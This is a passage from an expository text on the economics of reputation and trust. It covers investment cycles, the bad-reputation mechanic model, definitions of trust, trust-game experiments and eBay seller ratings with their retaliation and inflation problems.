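where λ is the rate at which shocks arrive, *c* is the cost of investing, and Δ(*x*) is how much more a firm with reputation *x* is worth if its quality is actually high.

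How Δ(*x*) varies with reputation depends on how customers learn. Suppose first that they learn from breakthroughs, such as prizes, which only a high-quality firm can have. A prize raises a reputation of 0.2 to 1 but adds only 0.1 to a reputation of 0.9, so a firm with a poor reputation has more to gain from quality. In equilibrium, firms invest while their reputation is below a cut-off and stop when it is above. Reputations therefore move in cycles. A firm that has recently won a prize stops investing, its reputation gradually falls as it goes without another, and it invests again once its reputation is below the cut-off.

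If customers learn from breakdowns, which only a low-quality firm can have, the incentives are reversed, because an exploding battery hurts a firm with a reputation of 0.9 far more than one with a reputation of 0.2. Firms invest when their reputation is above a cut-off and neglect quality when it is below. Those that start well never have a breakdown, and their reputations rise towards 1, while those that start badly are likely to have one eventually. After a breakdown, customers expect no investment, and the firm, with no reputation left to protect, never invests again.

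The absence of news lowers a firm's reputation in one of these markets and raises it in the other. If a high-quality firm wins a prize once in ten years on average, five years without a prize lower a firm's reputation from 0.9 to about 0.85, assuming its quality doesn't change. If a low-quality firm has an accident once in ten years on average, five years without an accident raise a firm's reputation from 0.9 to about 0.94.

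Most evidence is less conclusive than a prize or an explosion. The January 2010 version of *Reputation for Quality* covers cases in which no single event settles the matter. Beliefs close to 0 or 1 then hardly respond to news, much as in the table above, so the immediate gain from investing is largest for firms in the middle. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn show that if investment is cheap enough, there is an equilibrium in which firms with very low reputations invest too, because they expect larger gains once their reputation has started to rise.

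Like the firm that never recovers from a breakdown, the player in *The Reputation Trap* (Levine, 2021) can get stuck with a bad reputation. The player behaves dishonestly because of that reputation, and so keeps it. Levine finds that a very patient player escapes, but that for a range of intermediate patience the trap is the only equilibrium.

### The mechanic who replaces too many engines

When a competent firm works hard to avoid looking inept, its customers benefit. In *Bad Reputation*, Ely and Välimäki (2003) describe a case where the wish not to look bad harms everybody. A motorist with a faulty car decides whether to hire a mechanic. If she does, he learns whether the car needs a tune-up or a new engine, each equally likely, and then chooses which repair to do. Later motorists see which repair he did, but not which one the car needed.

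In *When is reputation bad?*, Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008) give the motorist a payoff of *u* for the right repair, −*w* for the wrong one, and 0 if she stays away, where *w* is greater than *u*. An honest mechanic has the same payoffs as his customer, so he wants to do the right repair. If motorists are certain that he is honest, there is an equilibrium in which they always hire him and both sides get *u* every time.

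Now suppose motorists think the mechanic might be a dishonest type who always replaces the engine. Take *u* = 1 and *w* = 2. A motorist expects to gain 1 from an honest mechanic who does the right repair and to lose 0.5 from a dishonest one, since only half the cars need a new engine. She therefore hires the mechanic only if the probability that he is dishonest is at most 2/3.

An honest mechanic replaces the engine in half of all cars and a dishonest one in every car, so each replacement doubles the odds that a mechanic is dishonest. If the probability starts at 0.1, it rises to 0.18, 0.31, 0.47 and 0.64 after one, two, three and four replacements in a row. A fifth raises it to 0.78, and nobody will hire him again. A single tune-up proves that he is honest.

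Suppose an honest mechanic has had four cars in a row that needed new engines, and the fifth needs one too. If he replaces the engine, he gets 1 now and nothing afterwards. If he does a tune-up, he loses 2 now but gets 1 from every later customer. With a discount factor of 0.9, those later payoffs are worth 9 today, so he does the tune-up, which is the wrong repair but is worth 7 to him rather than 1. In general, he prefers the tune-up if his discount factor is above (*u* + *w*)/(2*u* + *w*), which is 3/4 here.

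The fifth motorist can work out that an honest mechanic would give her a tune-up whatever was wrong with her car, and that a dishonest one would give her a new engine. She would lose 0.5 on average either way, so she stays away. Honest advice therefore stops at any belief above one half (*u*/*w* in general), because one more replacement would then push the belief above 2/3.

But if nobody hires him above one half, a replacement that would take the belief past one half is just as ruinous. He will avoid that one too, and motorists will foresee it:

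| Replacements that motorists think ahead | They stay away if the chance that he is dishonest is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.06 |

With a prior of 0.1, even the first motorist stays away, and the mechanic never gets a chance to prove himself. A smaller prior only makes the table longer, with one in a thousand taking eleven steps. The same small doubt that closes the market here made the monopolist rich in the chain-store example, by keeping entrants out of all but the last nine towns.

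This argument assumes that motorists always hire a mechanic who has proved his honesty. Wolitzky explains that without this assumption there can be equilibria in which motorists sometimes hire him, but his payoff still approaches zero as he becomes more patient. Under the same assumption, the collapse also happens if the dishonest mechanic earns money from each engine and plans ahead instead of following a fixed rule.

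### What the collapse depends on

The mechanic's patience hurts him. A less patient mechanic, with a discount factor of 0.7, would rather replace the fifth engine and lose his business than do a wrong repair to save it. Motorists could then trust his advice, so they would hire him until the belief passed 2/3. An honest mechanic would still have a 1-in-32 chance of starting with five bad engines in a row.

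The result also requires that motorists can stay away, and that they learn nothing about the mechanic if they do. The purchase game in the previous section had this feature, but there the first customer refused because she was already pessimistic about the firm. Here the first motorist may be almost certain that the mechanic is honest. Ely and colleagues also identify the condition that everything the mechanic can do to attract customers has some chance of making him look bad. An honest mechanic must sometimes replace engines, whereas a firm in the product-choice game never looks worse for working hard when customers see its effort.

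Better information helps less than one would hope. If later motorists could see exactly whether each repair was the right one, a necessary replacement would not harm the mechanic, and the problem would disappear. But suppose they get reports that are right 99% of the time. A correct report of a necessary replacement still raises the odds that he is dishonest by about 1%, and an incorrect one raises them a hundredfold. Ely and colleagues prove that with imperfect reports, however accurate, the market still collapses if the mechanic is patient enough. They also admit that when the reports are nearly perfect, their result only very weakly limits what he can earn, so accurate reports may well be enough for a mechanic of ordinary patience.

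Motorists may also think the mechanic is an incorruptible commitment type, who always does the right repair even when it hurts his reputation. With the payoffs used here, if they give this type a probability above one third, they hire him whatever they suspect about the other types. A small probability does not help much, because when both commitment types are unlikely, the incorruptible one must be many times more likely than the dishonest one, and the required ratio grows without limit as both become rarer. A normal honest mechanic can't solve the problem by imitating the incorruptible type, because after four engines in a row he still gains by doing a tune-up.

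Ely and colleagues mention that the mechanic could save himself by giving away enough money with each repair that motorists come whatever they expect him to do. With these payoffs, 0.5 per visit would cover a motorist's loss from a mechanic who always does the same repair. An honest mechanic would need two visits on average before he saw a car that needed only a tune-up and could clear his name. Ely and Välimäki also found that the mechanic's loss is avoidable if the motorists have long-run interests too. A motorist who expects to come back has a reason to try him at a small loss, because she can use what she learns.

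*Bad Reputation Under Bounded and Fading Memory* (Sperisen, 2018) examines the same market when motorists remember only recent periods. If they remember many periods, bad signals keep motorists away, their absence keeps later ones away, and the market still collapses. If they remember few, the mechanic has no reason to do wrong repairs, but only because motorists never learn enough to change their decisions. Sperisen found no fixed memory length that let motorists learn something useful without tempting the mechanic to do wrong repairs.

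Ely and colleagues see the same structure in other expert advice, such as that of doctors and stockbrokers. Wolitzky describes a related 2001 model by the economist Stephen Morris, in which an adviser may share the interests of the person he advises or may always favour one course of action. The two deal with each other twice, and the second time matters much more. An unbiased adviser then avoids the recommendation a biased one would make, even when it is right, and the biased adviser has the same reason to avoid it. In the only equilibrium, the first round of advice is unrelated to the facts.

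## How trust differs from reputation in the trust game

A customer who pays before seeing the product and a motorist who lets a mechanic choose the repair both depend on somebody who could take advantage of them. In 1990 the economist David Kreps reduced such dealings to a one-sided prisoners' dilemma, which he called the trust game. Player A decides whether to rely on player B. If A does, B decides whether to honour that trust or abuse it. The purchase game described earlier has the same form, with the customer as A and the firm as B. In general, A gains *G* if B honours the trust and loses *L* if B abuses it:

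| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A does not rely on B | 0 | 0 |
| A relies on B, who honours the trust | *G* | 1 |
| A relies on B, who abuses the trust | −*L* | 2 |

If A and B meet only once, B does better by abusing A's trust. A foresees this and stays away, so both get nothing, although both could have gained. Arce, in *Taking corporate culture seriously*, points out that this is the game's only subgame perfect equilibrium, and that it conflicts with intuition and with how people play in experiments.

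### When it pays to rely on someone

Suppose A is unsure what B will do and thinks B will honour the trust with probability *p*. Relying on B then brings A an expected *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*. This is better than staying away if

*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

If A could lose as much as A could gain, the threshold is 0.5, so a probability of 0.95 is more than enough. If the possible loss is 99 times the possible gain, the threshold is 0.99, and A should not rely on the same B because A would lose an average of four times the possible gain. At a probability of 0.95, relying on B is worthwhile only if the possible loss is less than 19 times the possible gain.

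Small changes in the terms can therefore reverse the decision. Someone who lends $100 at 10% interest to a borrower who is 95% likely to repay can expect to make $4.50. At 5% interest, the same lender would lose 25 cents on average and should refuse, although nothing about the borrower has changed. The formula assumes that A cares only about the average result and has no better use for the money. A lender who dislikes risk or has a good alternative would need a higher probability of repayment.

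B's reputation affects *p* but does not determine it. Let µ be the probability that B is a type that always honours trust, and *e* the probability that a normal B would honour it this time. Then

*p* = µ + (1 − µ)*e*

The same belief about B's type can give different values of *p*. If B's reputation is 0.1, *p* is 1 when a normal B is sure to honour the trust for the sake of later business, but 0.1 in the last round, when a normal B is sure to abuse it. In that last round, A should rely on B only if the possible gain is more than nine times the possible loss.

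### Belief, act or attitude

Scholars disagree about which part of this decision to call trust. The sociologist Diego Gambetta treats trust as a belief. In his account, A trusts B if A thinks B is likely enough to do something that matters to A, at a time when A cannot check. Trust is then a sufficiently high *p*. This account is the closest to reputation, but Gambetta's probability is about what B will do, while a reputation is about what B is like. Robbins (2016) also treats trust as a belief, about another person's trustworthiness in a particular matter, and explicitly distinguishes it from a decision to take a risk.

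Another sociologist, James Coleman, compared placing trust to placing a bet. A rational person places trust if *p*/(1 − *p*) is greater than *L*/*G*, which is the threshold above in another form. Trust is then an act, so two lenders with the same beliefs about a borrower can differ in whether they trust him if they charge different interest. The psychologist Morton Deutsch also defined trust as behaviour, but only where the loss from abuse would exceed the gain from compliance, so relying on someone is trust only if the threshold is above one half.

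The political scientist Russell Hardin was more interested in why A expects B to behave well. For Hardin, A trusts B when A believes that B has an interest in taking A's interests seriously, usually because B wants their relationship to continue. He called this "encapsulated interest". Trust is again a belief, but about B's incentives, so it does not require B to have a reputation for honesty. Even a B who is known to be normal may honour trust to keep A's business, as the patient firm does in the product-choice game.

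David Messick and Roderick Kramer, in their chapter in *Trust in Society*, base trust on the other person's presumed honesty and morality rather than on interests. In the formula for *p*, they focus mainly on µ, while Hardin focuses on *e*. A lender could expect repayment for either reason, but the two reasons lead to different predictions. An honest borrower will still repay when he is about to leave town, while one who repays only to keep his credit may not.

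The philosopher Annette Baier defined trust more narrowly. According to *Should we trust in trust*, she held that a person who trusts expects the other's good will. Her best-known example of reliance without trust is Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them. Trust in Baier's sense is an attitude that leaves a person open to betrayal as well as loss. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes a common version of this attitude as optimism that the other person will take care of what one has entrusted to them.

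This account is the furthest from reputation. A bank that holds a borrower's house as security may be 99% sure that he will repay and still expect no good will from him. The attitude is also hard to represent in the game except through the payoffs. If A would mind betrayal more than losing the same money through bad luck, *L* is larger than the money at stake and the threshold is higher.

In the usual sense given earlier, trust is a willingness to depend on another in a given matter while exposed to loss. This lies between Gambetta's definition of trust as a belief and Coleman's definition of it as an act. A may be willing to lend to B at 10% even if B never asks for a loan.

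Trustworthiness means honouring trust, whatever others believe. A person can be trustworthy in one matter but not in another, or only while there is future business to protect. People can also trust too much or too little. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) uses the term "trust calibration" for matching trust to the other party's true capabilities.

| | Reputation | Trust | Trustworthiness |
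|---|---|---|---|
| Who has it? | Those who hold a belief about B | A, who may rely on B | B |
| What does it concern? | B's type | What B will do for A in a given matter | What B does when someone relies on B |
| Do A's stakes matter? | No | Yes | Only if they affect B's temptation |
| Does it need a history? | Yes, to be more than a prior | No | No |

Before anyone has seen B act, B's reputation is only the prior, which is the same for every newcomer people know equally little about. A can still trust B at that stage because of the law, B's incentives or a general confidence in strangers.

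### Trust between strangers

Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995), in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, designed an experiment that excluded reputation, contracts and the threat of punishment. They gave both members of each pair $10. The first could send any part of it to the second, and the experimenters tripled the amount sent. The second then decided how much to send back. Each pair played once, and the procedure kept all decisions completely anonymous.

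A second mover who cared only about money would have kept all of it, so a first mover who expected this would have sent nothing. EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, a summary of the experiment, reports that only two of the 32 first movers sent nothing. Five sent the full $10, and the average was $5.16. First movers got back about $4.66 on average. Of the 28 second movers who had been sent more than $1, twelve returned $1 or nothing, and twelve returned more than the first mover had sent.

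The first movers knew nothing about the person they were relying on, and the second movers could not earn a good reputation by returning money. A game theorist could still say that each second mover had a reputation equal to the first mover's prior about students in general, but this reputation was the same for all of them, and nothing they did could change it.

First movers may have sent some of the money out of generosity rather than trust. Second movers returned about 30% of the tripled amount, less than the third that first movers needed to break even. First movers have also lost money on average in many later experiments, as Ashraf and colleagues (2006) point out in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*. If they sent money only as an investment, they would repeatedly be investing at a loss. Researchers have therefore compared the trust game with a similar game in which the recipient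 cannot return anything, so trust cannot explain the money sent.

In a second treatment, Berg and colleagues gave 28 new pairs a summary of what the first 32 had done. First movers sent only 20 cents more on average, which was not a statistically significant increase. But they got back an average of $6.46, which was $1.80 more than in the first treatment and left them with an average profit of $1.10. Of the 24 second movers who had been sent more than $1, only six returned $1 or nothing. The difference in repayments was significant only at the 10% level, so it is weak evidence that information about a group's past behaviour can make its members more trustworthy, even when none of them has an individual record.

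A feared rival has a reputation without being trusted. Entrants may be confident that a chain store will fight them, but they do not rely on it for anything.

A person can be trustworthy without being trusted or having a reputation. Two of the second movers in the first treatment received nothing. If one of them would have returned half of any amount sent, that person was trustworthy, even though nobody had trusted them or could have found out what they would do.

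### Lending to a borrower with a record

Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, added a record of past play to a similar game. One participant played a borrower who met eight lenders in turn, and each lender could see what had happened to the earlier ones. Ordinary borrowers earned more from a loan if they defaulted. The experimenters also gave some borrowers payoffs that made them prefer to repay, and told everyone the probability that a borrower had these payoffs.

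David Schmidt (1994), in *Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models*, summarises their design. In the sessions where the chance of a borrower who preferred to repay was 33%, the payoffs in an experimental currency were:

| | Lender | Ordinary borrower |
|---|---|---|
| No loan | 10 | 10 |
| Loan repaid | 40 | 60 |
| Loan not repaid | −100 | 150 |

Compared with refusing, a lender gained 30 from a loan that the borrower repaid and lost 110 from a default. The threshold was therefore 110/140, or about 0.79. The method used for the chain store gives the sequential equilibrium. The table shows what should happen as long as every lender has lent and every borrower has repaid:

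| Round | Belief that the borrower prefers to repay | Chance that an ordinary borrower repays | Overall chance of repayment | Chance that the lender lends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 0.79 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.64 |

The first lender lends to a borrower whose reputation is only 0.33, because even an ordinary borrower would repay so early in the game. The borrower's reputation doubles from round 5 to round 8, but lenders do not become more willing to lend. Ordinary borrowers become less likely to repay as the end approaches, which exactly offsets the better reputation.

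Camerer and Weigelt found that after many repetitions of the eight-round game, people played roughly as predicted. Default became more common towards the end. But borrowers repaid more often, and kept repaying for longer, than the equilibrium predicts. Lenders also sometimes lent to a borrower who had already defaulted, which never happens in this equilibrium.

Camerer and Weigelt explained the extra repayments with a "homemade prior". Lenders may have arrived believing that some borrowers with ordinary payoffs would act as if they preferred to repay. If lenders expect this of 17% of those borrowers, the initial belief rises from 0.33 to 0.44, and an ordinary borrower has no reason to default until round 5. The estimate was close to 17% both in the 33% sessions and in sessions where the experimenters had set the chance that a borrower preferred to repay at 10%. Camerer and Weigelt then ran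 sessions in which they gave no borrower a preference for repaying, and again estimated about 17%.

The agreement is striking, but it rests on little data. Schmidt explains that the prior in each design was estimated only from the first round in which many borrowers defaulted. His own analysis used all the rounds, including data from another team's experiments. Some of the modified models fitted well, but the size of the adjustment they needed varied between designs.

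The other team, John Neral and Jack Ochs, found a more basic problem. They first obtained results much like Camerer and Weigelt's, and then reduced what borrowers gained by defaulting. In equilibrium, this should not change how borrowers behave, but lenders should lend less often. Lenders randomise to keep ordinary borrowers indifferent between repaying and defaulting, and when borrowers gain less by defaulting, a lower chance of another loan is enough to do this. In the table above, for example, if a default were worth 100 instead of 150, the chance of a loan in the later rounds would fall from 0.64 to 0.44. Neither prediction held, and a homemade prior cannot explain these failures.

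However, their borrowers faced the same lender for six rounds, and Schmidt warns that this and other changes to the design could have had a large effect. A lender who plays every round has more to gain from finding out whether a borrower will repay. The experiments are good evidence that people build reputations and that lenders respond to them, but much weaker evidence that they calculate as the theory requires.

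Schmidt also suggests that a lender might forgive a default because the borrower may have forgotten to pay, or the cheque may have been lost in the post. Suppose everyone thinks that one action in twenty goes wrong in this way, and that ordinary borrowers always intend to default in round 7. A default then lowers the lender's belief that the borrower prefers to repay from 0.99 to 0.84. The last lender needs a belief of about 0.82 to lend, so the borrower still gets a loan. If the belief had started at 0.90, the default would have lowered it to 0.32, and the lender would have refused.

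### When every type is tempted to betray

In Camerer and Weigelt's game, lenders knew that the borrower might prefer to repay. In contrast, Pei (2020), in *Trust and Betrayals*, asks what reputation can achieve when everyone knows that every type would gain from betrayal.

A patient seller meets a series of buyers, each of whom buys at most once and can see how all earlier encounters ended. The seller gets 0 if the buyer stays away, 1 if she betrays his trust, and 1 − θ if she honours it. Her type is the cost θ, which lies between 0 and 1, never changes and is known only to her. A buyer relies on her only if he thinks the chance that she will honour his trust is at least γ, the same threshold *L*/(*G* + *L*) as before.

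If buyers knew her cost, the seller could earn at most 1 − θ per period. They would rely on her only when there was some chance she would honour their trust, so honouring it would have to be at least as good for her as betraying it. She could therefore do just as well by honouring it every time, which earns her at most 1 − θ. If she could make a binding promise to honour trust only a share γ of the time, she would earn 1 − γθ.

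Pei proves that when buyers are unsure of her cost, the highest payoff that a very patient seller can reach in equilibrium is approximately

(1 − γθ) × (1 − θ₁) / (1 − γθ₁)

where θ₁ is the lowest cost that buyers think possible. How likely they think that cost is makes no difference, as long as the probability is above zero. Suppose the possible costs are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and a buyer's possible gain and loss are equal, so that γ is one half:

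| Seller's cost | Highest payoff if buyers know the cost | Highest payoff if they do not | Payoff with a binding promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.70 |

The seller with the lowest cost gains nothing from the buyers' uncertainty, because there is no better type for her to imitate. Sellers with higher costs gain by imitating her. If the lowest possible cost were 0.02 instead of 0.2, a seller with a cost of 0.6 could earn 0.69, nearly as much as she could earn with a binding promise.

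In the usual models, one betrayal ruins a seller's reputation because the committed type never betrays anyone. In Pei's equilibria, even the lowest-cost seller sometimes betrays buyers. A betrayal therefore lowers the probability that buyers assign to that type without reducing it to zero, and the seller can rebuild her reputation by honouring trust again. A higher-cost seller honours trust less often, and when her reputation is nearly perfect, she betrays the next buyer for certain.

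The buyers must also remain willing to rely on her, which limits how much each encounter can change her reputation. When γ is one half, honouring trust cannot raise her reputation by more than a betrayal lowers it. Pei's sellers earn most when buyers learn slowly, because they can then betray many buyers without losing too much reputation.

This phase eventually ends, and if the seller betrays buyers too often at the start, it ends sooner and her payoff is lower. Afterwards buyers learn nothing more about her type. They stay away in some periods, and in the others they rely on her and she honours their trust, because one more betrayal would end all future sales.

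In an equilibrium that gives sellers close to their highest payoffs, a seller with a cost of 0.4 honours trust in about 44% of periods, betrays it in about 44% and has no buyer in the remaining 11%, with earlier periods counting for more. Buyers gain as much from her honesty as they lose from her betrayals, so on average they gain nothing. Buyers know that none of Pei's sellers is reliably trustworthy, but relying on one can still be reasonable if she is likely enough to honour their trust this time.

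Pei's results also cast doubt on a type that many reputation models assume, one that honours trust with the same probability in every period. He shows that a seller would choose to keep randomising like this only if she were indifferent to every outcome, with no cost of honouring trust and no benefit from a sale. But his own approach does not provide the guarantee that commitment types can provide in games such as the product-choice game. The payoffs in the table are the most that sellers can earn, and there is also an equilibrium in which no buyer ever relies on them. Pei notes that, as in the purchase game, a small chance of a committed type would not remove this equilibrium.

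## What seller ratings reveal about sellers

The lenders in Camerer and Weigelt's experiment could see the outcome of every earlier loan. People who buy from strangers online see less. Like player A in the trust game, they usually pay before the seller ships anything, and often all they know about the seller is a number the marketplace computes from earlier buyers' reports.

The best-known system of this kind belongs to the auction site eBay. *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) describes how it worked at the time. After each sale, the buyer and the seller could rate each other as positive, neutral or negative and add a one-line comment. A user's score was the number of people who had left positive ratings minus the number who had left negative ones. eBay showed this score on every listing, but a buyer had to click on it to see how many ratings were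 negative. In 2003 eBay began to show the percentage of positive ratings as well.

### From a score to a belief

A buyer can infer a seller's type from a score only if good sellers earn positive ratings more often than bad ones and the buyer knows roughly how much more often. If fear of a bad rating makes every seller behave equally well, the types pool, and the buyer can't infer anything about a seller's type from a high score.

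To show what a seller is like, the ratings must also all describe the same person's conduct as a seller. A name can pass to a new owner, and an owner with a bad record can register a new name. eBay's score also combined ratings for selling with ratings for buying, so a score of 200 could belong to someone who had paid 200 sellers promptly and never sold anything. *Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) found that about 65% of the traders in one eBay dataset had both bought and sold.

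Buyers also have to leave ratings, which takes a little time and mainly helps strangers. Purely self-interested buyers would not bother, but Resnick and colleagues mention earlier data in which about half of eBay's buyers left a rating.

### Selling matched postcards under different names

At least 15 studies have looked at whether eBay buyers respond to ratings. Most found that they do, but three found no effect of positive ratings. In one study, golf-club sellers with more than 675 positive comments earned $45.76 more per sale than newcomers, over 10% of the average price. However, experienced sellers may also write better listings, answer questions faster and have better goods. A researcher who cannot measure these advantages will attribute their effects to the ratings.

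Resnick and colleagues avoided most of this problem by having one dealer sell under several names. John Swanson, one of the paper's authors, dealt in vintage postcards and had a score above 2,000, with a single negative rating. He created seven new identities with no ratings and put together 200 pairs of closely matched lots, such as two batches of old Valentine cards. He randomly assigned one lot in each pair to his established name and the other to a new one. He listed the two lots in different weeks, with the same starting price and terms, and gave all buyers the same service.

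Two pairs were excluded because of a pricing mistake. In the other 198, 63% of the lots listed under the established name sold, compared with 56% of those under the new names. The established name did better in 81 pairs and worse in 58, and the other 59 were ties, mostly because neither lot sold. Allowing for unsold lots, Resnick and colleagues estimated that buyers were willing to pay the established seller 8.1% more, or about $1.23 on a typical lot.

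This estimate is imprecise. It is statistically significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1% to 19%. It also depends on how one treats lots with a single bidder, which sell at the starting price. The estimate rises to nearly 20% if one takes such a sale to show only that the next most interested person would have paid less than the starting price.

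Some of the difference may also have come from former customers bidding more because they remembered Swanson's good service, not because of his public score. Customers who had rated him before the experiment made up 24% of the bidders on lots sold under his established name and 11% on lots sold under the new names, counting each bidder once per lot. Resnick and colleagues could not rule out that this explained the whole effect. They found little evidence that the established name gained from having more lots on sale at once. The experiment covered only one dealer and one kind of goods.

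The premium also looks large compared with the problems buyers reported. In eBay data from 1999, 0.71% of sales by sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings and a clean record led to a neutral or negative rating. Sellers with at least 500 positive ratings and at most one bad rating received no neutral or negative ratings in 658 sales. Even if every reported problem had cost the buyer the full price, that difference would justify a discount of less than 1%. Buyers may have feared problems nobody reports, or thought that sellers with no ratings were much riskier.

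Resnick and colleagues then tested the effect of negative ratings. They bought lots from three of the new identities and left one or two complaints about each, saying the goods were not as described. Swanson sold another 35 matched pairs, this time comparing new names with and without complaints. The names without complaints sold 16 lots and those with complaints sold 14, and neither group got higher prices. With so few pairs, a modest effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

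But buyers had good reason to care about complaints. In the 1999 data, sellers with short records had a 2.5% chance of trouble in the next sale after a single neutral or negative rating, compared with 0.71% without one. Resnick and colleagues suspected that most bidders never clicked through to the details. Overall scores barely differed between the seller names in the comparison, since one complaint lowers a score of 12 only to 11.

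### After the first negative rating

Negative ratings seem to matter much more in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (Cabral and Hortaçsu, 2010), which follows eBay sellers over time. A seller's weekly sales grew by 5% on average before the first negative rating and shrank by 8% after it. At those rates, a seller with 100 sales a week would reach about 122 after four weeks of growth, or fall to about 72 after four weeks of decline. Further negative ratings arrived 25% faster than the first and had much less effect.

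Cabral and Hortaçsu's finding that later complaints have less effect than the first suggests that buyers think good sellers almost never fail. If so, one failure is enough to convince buyers that a seller is not good, and they learn little from further failures. Suppose instead that bad sellers disappoint buyers five times as often as good ones, and a buyer is 97% sure that a seller is good. One failure would lower that belief to 87% and a second would lower it to 56%, so the second would do more damage.

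These results are observational, so the rating may not have caused the whole drop in sales. A seller who is losing interest in the business might list fewer goods and pack them carelessly. Sales would then have fallen even if the disappointed buyer had left no rating.

### Two sellers with a score of 98%

Suppose good sellers satisfy 98% of their buyers and mediocre ones 95%, every buyer leaves an honest rating, and one seller in ten is good. Two sellers each have a score of 98%, one with 49 positive ratings out of 50 and the other with 4,900 out of 5,000.

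The formula from the first section gives a probability of only 0.17 that the seller with 50 sales is good. More than a quarter of mediocre sellers would, by luck, score 98% or better after 50 sales. A mediocre seller with 5,000 sales would have about 250 complaints and almost no chance of having only 100. A buyer can therefore be practically certain that the seller with the longer record is good, unless the business has changed since it earned most of those ratings.

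Even two records of the same length can deserve different beliefs if unhappy buyers don't always leave ratings. *Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2024) cites Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis's finding that buyers are less willing to leave a rating after a bad experience than after a good one. Many buyers leave no rating, so many bad experiences could go unrecorded. Bolton and colleagues found that about 70% of buyers and sellers left a rating in 2006 and 2007. They also mention a sample of 1,053 auctions from 2002 and 2003, in which only 40.7% of buyers did.

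Suppose two sellers have each made 2,000 sales, and 70% of their happy buyers leave a rating. One seller's unhappy buyers are just as likely to do so, while only 10% of the other's do:

| | Unhappy buyers speak up | Unhappy buyers mostly stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Unhappy buyers | 40 | 250 |
| Positive ratings | 1,372 | 1,225 |
| Negative ratings | 28 | 25 |
| Score | 98% | 98% |

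The seller with the silent customers disappoints one buyer in eight, compared with one in fifty for the other, but has slightly fewer negative ratings. Someone who knew the number of sales could divide each seller's positive ratings by it and get 69% for the better seller and 61% for the worse one, which hints at the difference. But this comparison is fair only if the happy customers of both sellers are equally likely to leave a rating.

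Hui and colleagues point out that it is still unclear how many sales it takes for ratings to reveal a seller's type. This matters to anyone who wants to enter the market, because good newcomers have to trade on poor terms until buyers can tell they are good.

### Buyers who feared retaliation

On eBay, buyers had a particular reason to stay silent about a bad sale, because sellers could rate them too. A seller could wait for the buyer's rating and, if it was negative, leave a negative rating in return.

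Bolton and colleagues examined about 700,000 sales in seven countries to see whether buyers and sellers respond to each other's ratings. Both rated in 64% of sales, compared with about 49% expected if they had decided independently whether to rate. Sellers rated 87% of buyers who had already rated them, but only 51% of those who had not. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.88 when the seller rated second and 0.35 when the buyer did. The order would have mattered much less if the ratings had agreed only because both people disliked the same sales.

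In 4,924 sales, the buyer and seller both left a problematic rating, meaning one that was negative, neutral or later withdrawn. The seller rated second in more than 85% of these sales. In another 3,239 sales, the buyer left a problematic rating and the seller left a positive one. More than 70% of those buyers rated second. These figures imply that when a buyer left a problematic rating first and the seller then rated the buyer, the seller's rating was also problematic at least 80% of the time.

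Bolton and colleagues suggest several reasons why sellers retaliated. Some were probably angry. Others may have wanted to deter later buyers from complaining, since those buyers could see in the seller's history how earlier complaints had ended. Retaliation also gave the seller something to bargain with, because eBay removed ratings if both sides agreed to withdraw them.

The obvious remedy is to stop people from responding to each other's ratings, but the ratings might then exaggerate how often sales go wrong, because many people leave a positive rating when they have received one or hope to. Bolton and colleagues compared two changes that would keep the existing system: hiding both ratings until neither side could react to the other's, and letting buyers add a further rating that sellers could not trace.

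eBay chose the untraceable ratings. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, explain that from May 2007 buyers could give one to five stars for the accuracy of the description, communication, shipping speed and shipping charges. eBay published only the averages, and only for sellers with at least ten such ratings in the past year. In May 2008 it went further and stopped sellers from leaving anything but positive ratings for buyers. Its announcement said that sellers were retaliating eight times as often as buyers and that buyers were more afraid than ever to be honest. Bolton (2023) reports that the marketplaces Etsy and Discogs have also moved to one-sided ratings.

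### When almost every rating is positive

Resnick and colleagues cite data in which only 1% of eBay sellers' ratings were negative. Ratings can also become more generous over time, as the economists Apostolos Filippas, John Horton and Joseph Golden described in an online labour market where employers did not want to harm the people they rated. Once most workers have top marks, anything less looks like a serious complaint, so a considerate employer gives top marks for ordinary work too.

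A buyer learns less from a five-star rating when poor sellers get five stars almost as often as excellent ones. Suppose excellent sellers at first get five stars in 80% of sales and poor sellers in 40%. A five-star rating then doubles the odds that a seller is excellent. Years later, excellent sellers get five stars in 98% of sales and poor sellers in 90%, although neither group has changed how it treats buyers. A five-star rating now raises the odds by only 9%.

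A lower rating is now more damaging, since it divides the odds by five instead of three, but it is also much rarer. Measured by relative entropy, which an earlier section used for customers' forecasting errors, each rating of an excellent seller now provides, on average, less than a sixth as much evidence as before. The seller would therefore need between six and seven times as many ratings to convince buyers equally well. Buyers who still read the scores by the old standard would think that most poor sellers were excellent.

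Rising ratings may mean that sellers have improved. One way to check is to ask buyers for a private opinion that will not affect the seller. Another is to define each rating in words. Klein and colleagues note that eBay told buyers what each star meant, so that four stars for shipping speed meant the seller had sent the item "quickly". Such definitions make a gradual change in standards less likely, but buyers can still disagree about what counts as quick.

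### Better sellers or better behaviour?

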